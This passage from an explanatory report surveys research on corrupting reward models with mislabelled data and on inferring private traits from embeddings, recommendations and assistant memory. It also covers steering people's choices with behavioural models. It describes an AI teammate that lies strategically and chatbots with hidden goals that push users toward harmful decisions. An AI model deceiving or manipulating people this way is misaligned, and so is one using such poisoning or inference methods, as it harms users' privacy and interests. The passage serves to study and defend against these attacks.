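Like reversed training, this search looks for low scores while trying to keep the text fluent. The 2019 run started from a model trained on novels and ended in explicit text, while REFORM started from a well-behaved model and found harmless text that the reward model undervalued. The effect of reversing a score therefore depends heavily on what the starting model readily writes. Training a very polite chatbot on a reversed score might at first produce little worse than answers that the reward model had misjudged. Longer training, or a weaker constraint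 to stay close to the starting model, could make the answers worse.

The reward models in this experiment were not especially accurate. On ordinary test pairs, they agreed with the human choice 63% of the time for one collection and 69% for the other. A reversed version of the first model would still pick the answer people preferred in 37% of cases, so it would be rather unreliable for use against them.

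Pathmanathan and Huang then repaired the models by generating corrected examples from the most influential 5% of the training pairs and training again. On average, the new reward models were more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling in parts of an answer, but slightly less robust to harmful words in capitals. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by 0.6 points for one collection and 1.7 for the other. The repair might also help an attacker, because a model that gives low scores to fewer good answers is a better guide to bad ones.

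The researchers also looked for the opposite error, bad answers that the reward model scored highly. A language model trained on the same comparisons with the labels swapped supplied the bad answers, and the search picked out wording that the reward model scored too highly.

Their paper also seems to contain a sign error. The printed formula for finding good answers that score low adds a fluency term to a quantity that the search minimises, so a positive weight on that term would favour unlikely words. The search considers only the likeliest next words, which limits the effect, and the code may well have the right sign. But the error shows how easy it is to get a sign wrong, even in work about reward models that give the wrong scores.

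### Retraining a reward model to prefer harm

In a 2026 experiment, Puri and Prakash used 1,000 mislabelled pairs to teach a reward model to favour harmful advice, without adding a minus sign to the scoring formula or otherwise changing it. The harmful answers sounded calm and competent and contained no slurs or threats, unlike the entries at the bottom of Christian and colleagues' lists.

In one pair, a 27-year-old has $11,000 of credit card debt at 22% interest and a new employer who will match retirement contributions up to 6% of pay. The sound answer recommends contributing enough to get the full match and putting all other spare money toward the debt. The harmful answer recommends skipping the match until the debt is paid off. It claims that the interest costs more in a month than the match is worth in a year, which is wrong by roughly a factor of ten. A hurried labeler could easily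 approve this answer. Because the harm comes from advice people would accept, a model that predicts what they reject would be of limited use in finding it.

Puri and Prakash's Llama-based reward model came to prefer the harmful answer in 86% of pairs after medical training and 97% after financial training, when tested on kinds of advice it hadn't trained on. Medical training raised the figure to 100% for home safety but only 55% for relationship advice. The effect was weaker on open-ended questions, though a second reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, preferred the harmful answer in 51% of those pairs after financial training.

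To test whether any narrow retraining would have this effect, Puri and Prakash trained the Llama-based model on another 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. This control model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of test pairs, so the harmful labels account for most of the effect.

The 9.5% is still surprising for a control trained on politeness. The control may have learned to favor hedging, since the polite answers were longer, vaguer and more heavily hedged than the alternatives, and the harmful answers in the test also hedged more than the sound ones. The figure rose to 19.4% in a second version that adjusted all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on.

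Politeness training also shrank the average lead of sound answers over harmful ones, from 37 points to 3. Puri and Prakash traced this to the model's internal representations, where narrow training of either kind pushed sound and harmful answers close together. Further training with harmful labels then moved them slightly past each other, reversing their order. Ten steps into a 63-step run, the lead had already fallen to 8 or 9 points, but the model preferred the harmful answer in only 8% of pairs in medical training and 3% in financial training.

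Puri and Prakash's retraining hardly changed the last layer, which produces the score, so comparing that layer with the original would show almost nothing. Reversing the model with a minus sign would flip the sign of every number in that layer, which anyone with a copy of the original would spot immediately.

The corruption is also hard to detect from scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The retrained versions lost about five points, but at 79.0 and 78.5 they still beat the unmodified Qwen-based reward model, which scored 77.9. A developer choosing by benchmark score would therefore pick either corrupted model over a clean competitor.

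The benchmark does not detect the change partly because little of its content resembles plausible bad advice. It covers factual accuracy, mathematics, following instructions and safety. Even on the safety questions, the corrupted models' scores fell by only 7 and 11 points and stayed above 85.

The benchmark also counts only whether the right answer gets the highest score, not by how much, so the result was not directly affected when the spread of scores shrank to between a third and a sixth of its original size. A developer who plotted the scores would notice the shrinkage but couldn't conclude much from it, because the spread also shrank for the politeness control. A test that paired sound advice with harmful advice would have exposed the problem at once, but the developer would have to think of running it.

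Puri and Prakash present this as a supply-chain risk, since developers routinely download reward models that others have published. They did not train a chatbot with the corrupted reward model, so, as they acknowledge, the damage to a chatbot is an inference. They also ran most versions of the experiment only once, on two models from the same developer, with advice written entirely by AI. The result is good evidence that a small amount of bad data can overturn a reward model's judgment of advice, but weaker evidence about how a chatbot trained with that model would behave.

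### A reversed toxicity predictor

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) reports a chemistry demonstration that often comes up in discussions of reversal. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for medicines, had accepted an invitation to speak about misuse at an arms-control conference in Switzerland. To prepare, it changed its software to reward the toxicity it normally penalised.

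The software proposed 40,000 highly toxic molecules within hours, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) puts the time at under six hours. Nobody made any of the molecules. The researchers, who had spent decades using computers to improve health, wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us". They called the experience a wake-up call for their field and recommended ethics training for students, a hotline for reporting misuse and more control over access to published models.

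In both the chemistry case and OpenAI's accident, a small change to a system that worked well made it optimize for what it had previously avoided. The chemistry case also shows that someone can make such a change deliberately and quickly to a tool built to protect people.

But a toxicity predictor is a much better guide to harm than a reward model. It estimates a physical property that chemists can measure, and drug developers most need it to be accurate at the toxic end of its scale. Reward models learn from opinions about which answer is better, and Christian and colleagues found them least reliable at the harmful end of their scale.

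Errors also matter less in chemistry. Some of the 40,000 predictions are probably wrong, because a search for extreme scores tends to find a model's mistakes as well as its successes. But a laboratory could check them, and a single correct one would be dangerous. Cruel messages can't be checked in the same way, because a message that devastates one reader can mean nothing to another. Someone with a list of very low-scoring messages would have to send them, or first learn much more about a particular person, to find out which ones hurt that person.

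## Learning about one person from embeddings, recommendations and assistant memory

Unlike a reward model trained on strangers' choices, recommenders and assistants hold facts about particular people, often in a form nobody can read directly. How much an attacker can learn about a person depends on what the attacker can see. An insider or a thief may have the user embeddings. A friend may see only what a service recommends to that person. A caterer who deals with the person's AI assistant sees what the assistant orders, but not the embeddings or recommendations.

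### Predicting a trait from an embedding

A user embedding can carry information about age without having an entry marked "age", because it summarises what someone watches, and people of different ages tend to watch different films. An attacker who knows the ages of some users can train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to predict age group from their embeddings. The classifier can then guess the age group of every other user, including those who never told the service their age.

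*FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately a classifier could infer users' gender and age from a recommender's embeddings. It assumed that the attacker knew the trait for 20% of users and tested the classifier on the other 80%. The users came from MovieLens 1M, a public collection of a million film ratings. The classifier identified gender with a balanced accuracy of 70% to 72%, depending on which of three recommenders had produced the embeddings. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for each group, so guessing would score 50%. With age split into three bands, the classifier scored 55% to 62%, where guessing would score 33%. It could infer these traits even though all three recommenders had kept each person's viewing history on that person's own device.

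On a smaller dataset of about 1,000 users, the figures for gender fell to between 59% and 61%, perhaps because the attacker had fewer examples to learn from. But a low score doesn't prove that an embedding is safe. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which looks for patients' recorded race in the internal numbers of language models, notes that a stronger classifier may find what a simple one misses.

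An attacker who relies on a classifier can only look for traits that some users have already disclosed. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, largely remove that limit. The researchers, who work at Amazon, treat an embedding as a mixture of typical behaviours. If 70% of someone's shopping looks like a dog owner's and 30% looks like a new parent's, then approximately:

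person's embedding = 0.7 × typical dog owner + 0.3 × typical new parent

A program called a sparse autoencoder learns a large set of these ingredients from many embeddings and describes each person with only a few of them. A language model then names each ingredient after reading the purchase histories of some people in whom it is strong. After that, anyone can type a description such as "new parents" and get a ranked list of users.

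The researchers tried this on 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 American consumers, who had reported in a survey whether they had recently become parents or moved home. A randomly chosen person who had been through one of these events ranked above a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The top of the list contained 5.3 times as many people who had been through one as a random selection of the same size.

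That would be very useful for writing to thousands of households, but much less useful for learning about one. If 3% of customers had a new baby, about 84% of the people on a list 5.3 times better than chance would still not have one. The method also needs the purchase histories of the example users. Even so, Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that searching embeddings in plain language makes it easier to infer sensitive traits. They add that naming the ingredients also lets a company find and remove the sensitive ones.

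### From unlabelled films to a named viewer

Some companies share embeddings with outside firms because they assume nobody can read several hundred unlabelled numbers. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, tested this assumption on embeddings that a language model had produced from plot summaries of films and books. Their attacker had no text from the service, but had access to the same language model and a list of titles that the catalogue might contain. The attacker used the model to embed each title, then ranked the titles by how close their embeddings were to each of the service's embeddings.

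The researchers scored each ranking as one divided by the position of the correct title, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5, and then averaged the scores. With one popular language model, the average was 0.91 for 1,000 films and still 0.86 for 5,000. A random order would score less than 0.01. Books were harder, at 0.68 for 1,000 titles, perhaps because a synopsis has less in common with the title.

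The attack assumes that the attacker knows which language model the service used. In a preliminary test, Beková and Alves could identify the right model from a short list of candidates, but they don't claim this would work for every model.

Naming the films becomes dangerous when the attacker also has a table of ratings from which the service has removed the users' names. Suppose Ben has told a colleague that he gave five stars to two obscure documentaries and one star to a popular musical. For each anonymous user, the colleague can take each of these three films, find the most similar film that the user gave the same number of stars, and add up the three similarities. The user with the highest total is probably Ben. The colleague then has the rest of Ben's ratings, including those for films he would never mention at work.

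Beková and Alves found that a handful of known ratings was often enough to identify the user, although they plot this result without giving numbers. They also had a language model rewrite the film descriptions without titles, actors or other obvious clues. For attackers who used titles, this cut the score to between 0.06 and 0.17. Attackers who used AI-written descriptions still scored between 0.32 and 0.51 and could identify users effectively. The rewritten descriptions also made the recommender worse at predicting ratings.

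### Seeing only the recommendations

An attacker without embeddings or ratings may still be able to see what a service recommends. Joseph Calandrino and colleagues showed in *You Might Also Like* (2011) that changes in public recommendations can reveal a particular customer's private activity.

For example, an online bookshop lists under each book what else its buyers bought. Maria has posted reviews of four little-known books, on beekeeping, Welsh poetry, canal boats and lace. One week, a guide to living with Parkinson's disease moves up the lists for all four books. Hardly anyone else is likely to own all four, so Maria probably bought the guide.

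This works only because the books are obscure. If a book has 12 buyers and one of them already owned the guide, Maria's purchase doubles the overlap and may well move the guide up the list. If the book has 100,000 buyers, her purchase has no noticeable effect. The observer must also already know some of Maria's purchases and have seen the lists before they changed.

A single list of recommendations can help an attacker guess a personal trait. Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, gave an attacking program only the ten films a recommender had suggested to each person. The program guessed the person's gender correctly 71% of the time on each of two datasets, compared with 51% and 52% when the lists were random. Replacing seven of the ten films with random ones lowered its success rate to 66% on one dataset and 57% on the other. By the recommender's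 scoring, these mixed lists kept 55% and 67% of their original value.

The comparison with random lists shows that the real lists carry some information about gender. But about 71% of the people in MovieLens 100K, one of the two datasets, are men. Unless the test group was more balanced, always answering "male" would have been just as accurate. Li, Fang and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of men and women.

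The same question applies to *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (Zhang and Liu, 2026), a larger study that tried to infer three traits from lists of 20 recommended films. In the simplest case, the attacker had the list and knew the traits of some other users. In the most demanding case, the attacker also had other users' viewing histories, used them to build a stand-in for the recommender, and then used the stand-in and the films' titles to extend each list to 50. The first column of figures below comes from the makeup of MovieLens 1M, the study's dataset.

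| Trait | Always giving the commonest answer | Best result from the list alone | Best result with other users' histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 72% | 71% | 76% |
| Age, in seven bands | 35% | 35% | 47% |
| Occupation, from 21 | 13% | 13% | 21% |

By this measure, the list alone was almost useless. The better results in the last column required both the viewing histories and the traits of 90% of the other users, which few people outside the company would have. On music recommendations, the best result for gender was 65%.

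Guessing traits from a single list of recommendations is unreliable for any one person. Watching for changes in the recommendations takes longer and requires some prior knowledge, but it can reveal a specific purchase that the person had good reason to keep private.

### Dealing with someone's assistant

An assistant that acts for its user reveals information about that user to everyone it deals with. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an outsider can learn this way. The attacker in the study is someone the assistant is supposed to talk to, such as a collaborator or a service provider. They can only make ordinary requests and see what the assistant chooses. They can't log in to the user's account, see the assistant's memory or ask what is in it.

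The paper's main example is diet. The attacker asks the assistant to suggest a restaurant without mentioning food, and it suggests vegetarian places. The user may be vegetarian, or the best restaurants nearby may happen to be. Asking again would show whether the choice was a fluke, but it wouldn't distinguish between these two explanations. So the attacker asks the assistant to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet, because a meat order would reveal nothing about the user if the attacker had asked for meat. If the assistant orders a vegetarian menu, the nearby restaurants no longer explain both choices, while a meat-heavy menu would be evidence that the user isn't vegetarian.

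Some invented figures show how quickly the evidence builds up. Suppose 5% of people are vegetarian, and an assistant picks a vegetarian option 95% of the time for them and 20% of the time for everyone else. After the restaurant suggestion, the probability that the user is vegetarian rises from 5% to 20%. It rises to 54% after the catering order, and to 85% after a third vegetarian choice in another unrelated task.

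The researchers' method, UMPeek, keeps a list of possible facts about the user but doesn't calculate probabilities. It chooses each new request to distinguish between the remaining explanations, and accepts a fact if the assistant's choices support it and none contradict it.

UMPeek, allowed up to 16 follow-up requests, scored 0.619 in tests on four public collections of tasks and three memory systems. The best of seven earlier methods scored 0.100. A score of 1 means that the attacker recovered every fact the assistant was using and added no false ones.

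The gap overstates UMPeek's advantage, because several of the earlier methods try to extract stored text and none was accessible here. It is more informative to compare UMPeek with a version that asked a fixed series of questions. On a smaller sample, the full method scored 0.651 and the fixed version 0.281, although both asked about 15 follow-up questions. The assistant's first reply alone scored 0.003. Most of what the attacker learned therefore came from choosing the next question well. More than a third of the facts that UMPeek accepted on this sample were still wrong.

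Li, Xiao and colleagues then tested three commercial memory services, from Google, Amazon and the startup Mem0. UMPeek scored 0.500 and the best earlier method 0.180, with at most three requests each. Each service had 20 targets, with one fact to find per target, so UMPeek found 30 of the 60 facts. One earlier method found 27 but scored far lower because, on average, only about one in nine of its claims was right. Someone who can check a claim another way, or who loses nothing by being wrong, might do nearly as well with the cruder method.

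The conversation histories came from *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a synthetic set of chats between invented people and an assistant. Each of its multiple-choice questions has four reasonable answers, only one of which suits the particular user, so a stored preference is more likely than usual to affect the answer. Real people are less consistent, and much of what they ask an assistant to do doesn't depend on their tastes.

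The scores also cover only facts that the researchers had confirmed the service still held, a condition that can exclude most facts. In a separate test, OpenClaw, a personal assistant that keeps its own long-term notes, had retained only 28 of the 206 facts they checked. For the 25 retained facts they went on to test, its first reply revealed the preference. Poor memory protects an assistant's user by accident, but developers are working hard to improve memory.

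### What the defences cost

The researchers tried three defences. PrivacyChecker checks whether the information in each reply is appropriate to share. A second defence, based on theory of mind, assesses what the other party could do with the reply. The third, Stateful Counterfactual Exposure Control, determines what the assistant would have chosen without any knowledge of the user. If the personalised choice differs, the defence counts the difference as evidence that the attacker could use, and it withholds choices once too much of this evidence has built up.

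The table gives UMPeek's average score against each defence, followed by the assistant's scores on the four collections of tasks. A good defence would have a low UMPeek score and high assistant scores.

| Defence | Attacker's score | Multiple choice | Everyday tasks | Using tools | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Theory of mind | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
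| Stateful Counterfactual | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The strongest defence reduced the attacker's score from roughly 0.49 to 0.187, a drop of a little over 60%. The starting score is an estimate, based on Li, Xiao and colleagues' report that the first two defences left the attacker with about 65% and 90% of the undefended score. It differs from the 0.619 in the main experiment because this test used a smaller sample with a different average.

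It also made the assistant less useful. On the multiple-choice questions the assistant scored 0.48, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 with the other two defences. None of the settings the researchers tried both stopped the attack and kept the assistant as useful as it was without a defence, because the attacker learns from the same changes in behaviour that make the assistant's memory useful to the user. In the diet example, the assistant might have ordered a mixed buffet without personalisation, but with it the assistant orders vegetarian food.

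Removing the comparison with an unpersonalised choice clearly weakened the defence, raising the attacker's score in that test from 0.179 to 0.242. Removing the running count across requests raised it only to 0.190. A limit on the number of requests would have to be very strict to make up the difference, since three requests were enough to find half the facts on the commercial services.

None of the defences did much to stop the attacker from predicting what the assistant would choose for the user next. The researchers scored these predictions separately, on tasks the attacker hadn't seen, and the average was 0.27 under the strongest defence and 0.28 under the weakest. Without any defence, the score in the main test was 0.289, so the choices were never very predictable in this experiment. Still, an attacker who can name fewer facts about someone may be about as good at anticipating their choices.

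### How small leaks combine

Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026) argue in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* that checking each of an assistant's replies separately is the wrong way to look for privacy leaks. A reply that suggests a vegetarian buffet, for example, reveals little, and an inspector who checked replies this way might approve them all. The paper divides the ways personal information escapes into four channels and follows a private medical event in a user's calendar through all of them.

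An assistant that reads the entry when its task doesn't require it causes data-access leakage, even if it never mentions the event to anyone. Inferential leakage occurs if the assistant concludes that the user has a health problem. Behavioral leakage occurs if that conclusion changes the assistant's recommendations and someone else sees them. Compositional leakage occurs when an observer pieces together several recommendations that would each have revealed little alone.

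The classifiers that infer age from an embedding exploit inferential leakage. The bookshop lists that expose Maria are behavioral leakage, and so is a single vegetarian suggestion. UMPeek exploits compositional leakage by combining a series of such suggestions. Data-access leakage may be invisible to the user. For example, a shopping agent might send someone's home address to an outside tool without displaying it.

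Salha-Galvan and Xu want privacy audits to cover long series of interactions, track information inside the system and measure usefulness alongside privacy. Their position paper reports no experiments, but UMPeek's results support the first proposal. On the research systems, its first reply revealed almost nothing, while its later replies revealed a lot.

They object when a system infers something sensitive that the task doesn't need, or reuses it where the user wouldn't expect. They don't object to inference itself, because an assistant couldn't personalise anything without it. This distinction is sensible but can be hard to apply. A shop that works out that a customer has a new baby can recommend a pushchair, and most parents would probably accept that. But Kozaczuk and colleagues could search by name for the same inference when it was stored in an embedding.

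### From preferences to fears

The experiments recovered gender, age, occupation, recent life events and tastes, but none measured whether an attacker could recover a fear or an aversion. The closest they come is the one-star ratings in a re-identified history like Ben's, and most of those probably mean that the person was bored.

Knowing someone's preferences can be enough to harm them. For example, a gambler's clicks would show an attacker that bonus bets are an effective lure. Knowing about a single purchase can also be enough, such as when someone buys a guide to living with Parkinson's disease and hasn't told her employer she has it.

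Assistants do store more intimate material, such as a fear of failure recorded in one of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues collected. They also found health information in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to save it unless the user asked. That percentage is approximate because a language model classified the memories, and it agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time on the personal-data categories. The percentage also covers only what the assistant had stored, which an outsider would still have to extract.

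Fears may be harder to infer from an assistant's choices than tastes are. A taste leads to a visible choice, such as a hotel with a good view for photographs, whereas a café chosen because the user fears dogs looks like any other café. UMPeek can use an option that the assistant explicitly rules out as evidence, but it gives no weight to one that the assistant doesn't mention.

Choices also reveal what someone wants more readily than why they want it. A user whose assistant books trains to both Rome and Berlin may be afraid of flying, worried about the climate or fond of trains. In the diet example, Li, Xiao and colleagues conclude that the user is vegetarian but infer nothing about the user's health or ethics. Someone who wanted to frighten or blackmail the user would often need to know the reason.

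An assistant sometimes reveals a personal detail when it explains a recommendation. In one of the tests on Amazon's service, the reply favoured an aquarium because calm aquatic environments helped the user to focus. If an assistant explained a train booking by mentioning its user's panic attacks, an attacker who read that one message wouldn't need to infer the fear behind the booking.

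## Using a model of a person to steer their choices

Facts about a person help an attacker most when they predict what the person will do next. An attacker with a model that predicts this well can practise on it. A fraudster, for example, might test messages on the model before sending one to a pensioner. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used three simple computer games to test whether tactics learned on a model also work on real people.

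### Three games with a hidden opponent

The researchers began with records of people playing each game normally. They trained a small neural network on these records to predict a player's next choice from the choices and results so far, which makes it a preference model. They then froze the network and trained a second program to steer it. The second program earned points whenever the network did what the researchers wanted, and it adjusted its tactics to earn more. It needed an enormous number of attempts, so training it on people would have taken far too long. Finally, the researchers tested the trained program on new people.

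| Game | People whose play trained the model | New people steered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target square |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 without steering |
| Investing, with a greedy partner | 232 | 209 | The partner earned more than one that repaid at random |
| Investing, with a fair partner | 232 | 155 | The gap between the two players' earnings shrank |

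The steering program started each game with no information about the player. The network had learned its general model from other people's data. In the first and third games, it also tracked the player's choices and passed a running summary to the program, which adapted its tactics.

In the first game, players chose between two squares 100 times. If the chosen square held a reward, a smiley face worth one cent appeared. The program decided where to put rewards before each choice, and it had to give each square exactly 25 rewards. The network was trained on data from Dan and Loewenstein (2019), who had launched a competition based on this task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to test whether psychological principles or quantitative models influence choices better.

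Players see only what is behind the square they choose, and the program exploited this. In simulations, it put rewards behind the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and behind the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Some simulated players tried the other square, got nothing and usually went back to the target. The program then put a reward behind the other square. Each square had 25 rewards in total, so an auditor who only counted them would see nothing wrong.

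Real players chose the target 70% of the time. The paper compares this with an even split, not with a group that received the same rewards in random order. The program did better against the network, which chose the target 76% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new players may have differed from those in the training data. They also say that, more generally, steering can create situations that are rare in normal play, where the network's predictions are poor.

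Steering lost most of its effect when it was based on the wrong model of how a player learns. The researchers trained another steering program on simulated players that followed Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards. It got those players to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the network trained on people to choose it only 58% of the time. The program trained on that network got the Q-learning players to choose the target 55% of the time.

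In the second game, players saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind but not for the rare kind, which made up a tenth of the total. The program controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and received no information about the player. It placed more of them late in the game, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out enough that players wouldn't become alert. Errors rose by about 23%. The analysis excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, which may have removed some of the people most affected.

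The third game lasts ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and decides how many to give a partner. The amount given is tripled, and the partner chooses how much to return. People played the investor and the steering program played the partner. The greedy version learned from data alone to repay generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and return nothing in the last round, as in an old confidence trick.

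The fair version used the same method but aimed for an even split. If the investor hands over 10 units, the partner receives 30, and returning 10 leaves both players with 20. If the investor hands over fewer than 5, the partner ends up with less than the investor even if it returns nothing. The fair version therefore also repaid generously in the early rounds, to encourage later investments large enough for an even split.

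Dezfouli and colleagues showed that tactics developed on a model can also work on people whose data were not used to train it. But the players had little reason to look for a trick, because the stakes were small. They received 40 cents for taking part, and even in the investment game, keeping every unit would have earned them only two dollars.

### Steering people through advice

Attackers seldom control someone's rewards, but they may control the advice the person receives. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) altered the explanations that came with an AI system's recommendations, but not the recommendations themselves. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year in one task and whether a defendant would reoffend in another. Each time, they saw the AI's recommendation and how much each detail,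 such as age or occupation, had contributed to it.

Li and Yin collected 15 judgments from each of 272 people across four tasks. They trained a network to predict a person's decision from the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation. Then, among explanations that supported the AI's recommendation, they searched for the one most likely to produce a decision they had chosen in advance. In the income task, the chosen decision was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman. In the reoffending task, it was "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "won't" for every white one.

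New participants who saw the altered explanations treated the groups less equally. The gap between groups in false positives, such as wrongly predicting that someone would reoffend, was significantly larger in both of these tasks. In a third task, spotting political bias in text, the gap in false negatives was larger. The evidence from the fourth, about toxic comments, was weaker. The effect was real but inconsistent, with three of the eight comparisons (two measures on each of four tasks) significant at the 5% level.

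The network predicted only between 65% and 79% of the yes-or-no decisions correctly. It was least accurate on the political bias task, where one of the clearest effects appeared. A rough model may be enough to shift the average decision of many people, even if the attempt fails with some of them.

Participants rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than the standard ones, but each participant saw only one kind. The ratings also don't show whether people would have found the tampering if they had looked for it. Li and Yin also used the method to steer people toward decisions that were probably correct, and accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

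In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) built an AI teammate that used a model of people's trust to decide when to give a wrong answer, since an adviser that is always wrong soon loses its influence. Teams of three students played 25 rounds of trivia and divided points among themselves and the AI according to whose answer they trusted. The AI answered correctly 75% of the time in ten rounds and tried to lower the team's score in the other 15. When it lied, it gave the same answer as the team's most accurate player if that player was wrong in that round.

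The researchers compared two models of trust, one adapted from psychological theory and one learned from the teams' behaviour. Scores fell significantly in the 13 teams attacked using the learned model. In the 12 attacked using the theoretical model, the fall could have been due to chance. The teams came to trust the AI less, but only after it had made them lose points. The main comparison is between earlier and later rounds, so tiredness might explain part of the fall, though it wouldn't explain why one attack worked better than the other.

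This attack depends on finding out after every round who was right. Musaffar and colleagues acknowledge that most real decisions don't give such quick, clear feedback, and they consider the attack largely ineffective outside the laboratory.

### Looking for signs of steering

People may not notice that someone is steering them, but their behaviour might show it. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 conference paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes a test based on records of users' choices. The test fits a very small network to each person's record and calculates where the person's leaning would settle if the same event kept recurring.

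For unrewarded choices in a two-option game, this settling point was −0.24 in normal play and +1.11 under steering. If these figures are log-odds, as the paper's units suggest, players chose the option about 44% of the time in normal play and 75% under steering. Steered players kept favouring an option that no longer gave rewards. An auditor would look for users whose settling point had moved outside the normal range.

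People's habits also change for reasons other than steering. If a company steered 1,000 of its million users, a test for steering that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 10,000 false alarms. An outside auditor would also need the company's logs.

George and colleagues found that a person's settling point before any steering predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% of people who resisted had started with almost no leaning either way. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, some of this correlation would appear automatically, because people who start low have further to rise. Even so, a usable susceptibility score would help a manipulator choose targets as readily as it would help an auditor protect them.

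Live warnings have a similar drawback. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a monitor that points out manipulative tactics while the user talks to a chatbot. In one condition, the warnings made people less likely to comply but no more aware of the manipulation, so the monitor was itself steering them to some extent. People who trusted AI more were easier to manipulate and less aware of it, and a monitor covering many conversations could identify them. *AI Watchdog* concludes that the monitor should run on the user's own device.

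### Messages tailored to a profile

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that did most to support the common assumption that a chatbot becomes much more persuasive when it knows who it is talking to. The experiment now supports that assumption less clearly. It had 900 people debate social and political questions with another person or with GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

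GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent without them 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. But this comparison changes both the opponent and the information. The effect of the information alone is the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them, which the original paper also reported as significant.

That was a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the odds of greater agreement were 48.7% higher with the personalised version, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. On the same scale as the 64.4%, it was more persuasive about 60% of the time, with a range from 49% to 69%, so personal information may have helped a lot or not at all.

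*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with enough participants to measure small effects. In total, 76,977 British adults took part, and 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. A chatbot told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by about 8.3 points compared with a control group. Using personal information about the participants added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1.

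Instructing the chatbots to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points, about five times as much as personal information did. Methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a preference model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. In a process that resembles practising, the system drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the model predicted would shift opinion most. This increased the shift by 2.3 points for open models, but by only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. For a small open model that could run on a laptop, the shift rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. In these experiments, a model of how people in general respond increased persuasion more than a profile of the listener did.

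The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Salvi and colleagues' interval is wide enough to include a very small benefit, partly because only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. They also measured their main result against human opponents, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with chatbots.

The larger study supplied more personal information, so the amount of information doesn't explain the difference. Its chatbots received participants' existing opinions and their written reasons, and some of the training methods added nine demographic and political details. But a chatbot without a profile could read what the person wrote during the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average, so a profile may have added little that the chatbot wouldn't soon have learned. On many political questions, the same facts may also be the best argument for nearly everyone.

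Later work fits this explanation. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 persuaded people 66% of the time, compared with 45% for human persuaders. The model mostly supplied information and asked very little about what the listener knew or wanted. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives, but no instructions about which tactics to use, steered people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions.

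A message tailored to a wrong profile can work less well than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. An attacker who infers a profile from outside runs this risk, since many of the facts that UMPeek accepted about assistants' users were wrong.

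The results also depend on what researchers measure. A person can find a message convincing without changing their mind, or change their mind without acting differently. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews studies in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on what they donated. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) surveyed people about their motivation before and after a month of messages encouraging exercise, and asked them to rate the messages. AI-written messages scored 3.79 out of 5, with or without an algorithm that learned which kind of message to send.

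These trials provide little evidence about the profiles that would be most dangerous. Salvi and colleagues gave the chatbot demographic facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues added political opinions. Neither team told the chatbot that the listener was in debt, recently bereaved or trying to stop gambling. Someone's age may hardly change the best argument about school uniforms, but knowing that a person is desperate for money could greatly change which offer they can be persuaded to accept.

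### Simulating a particular person

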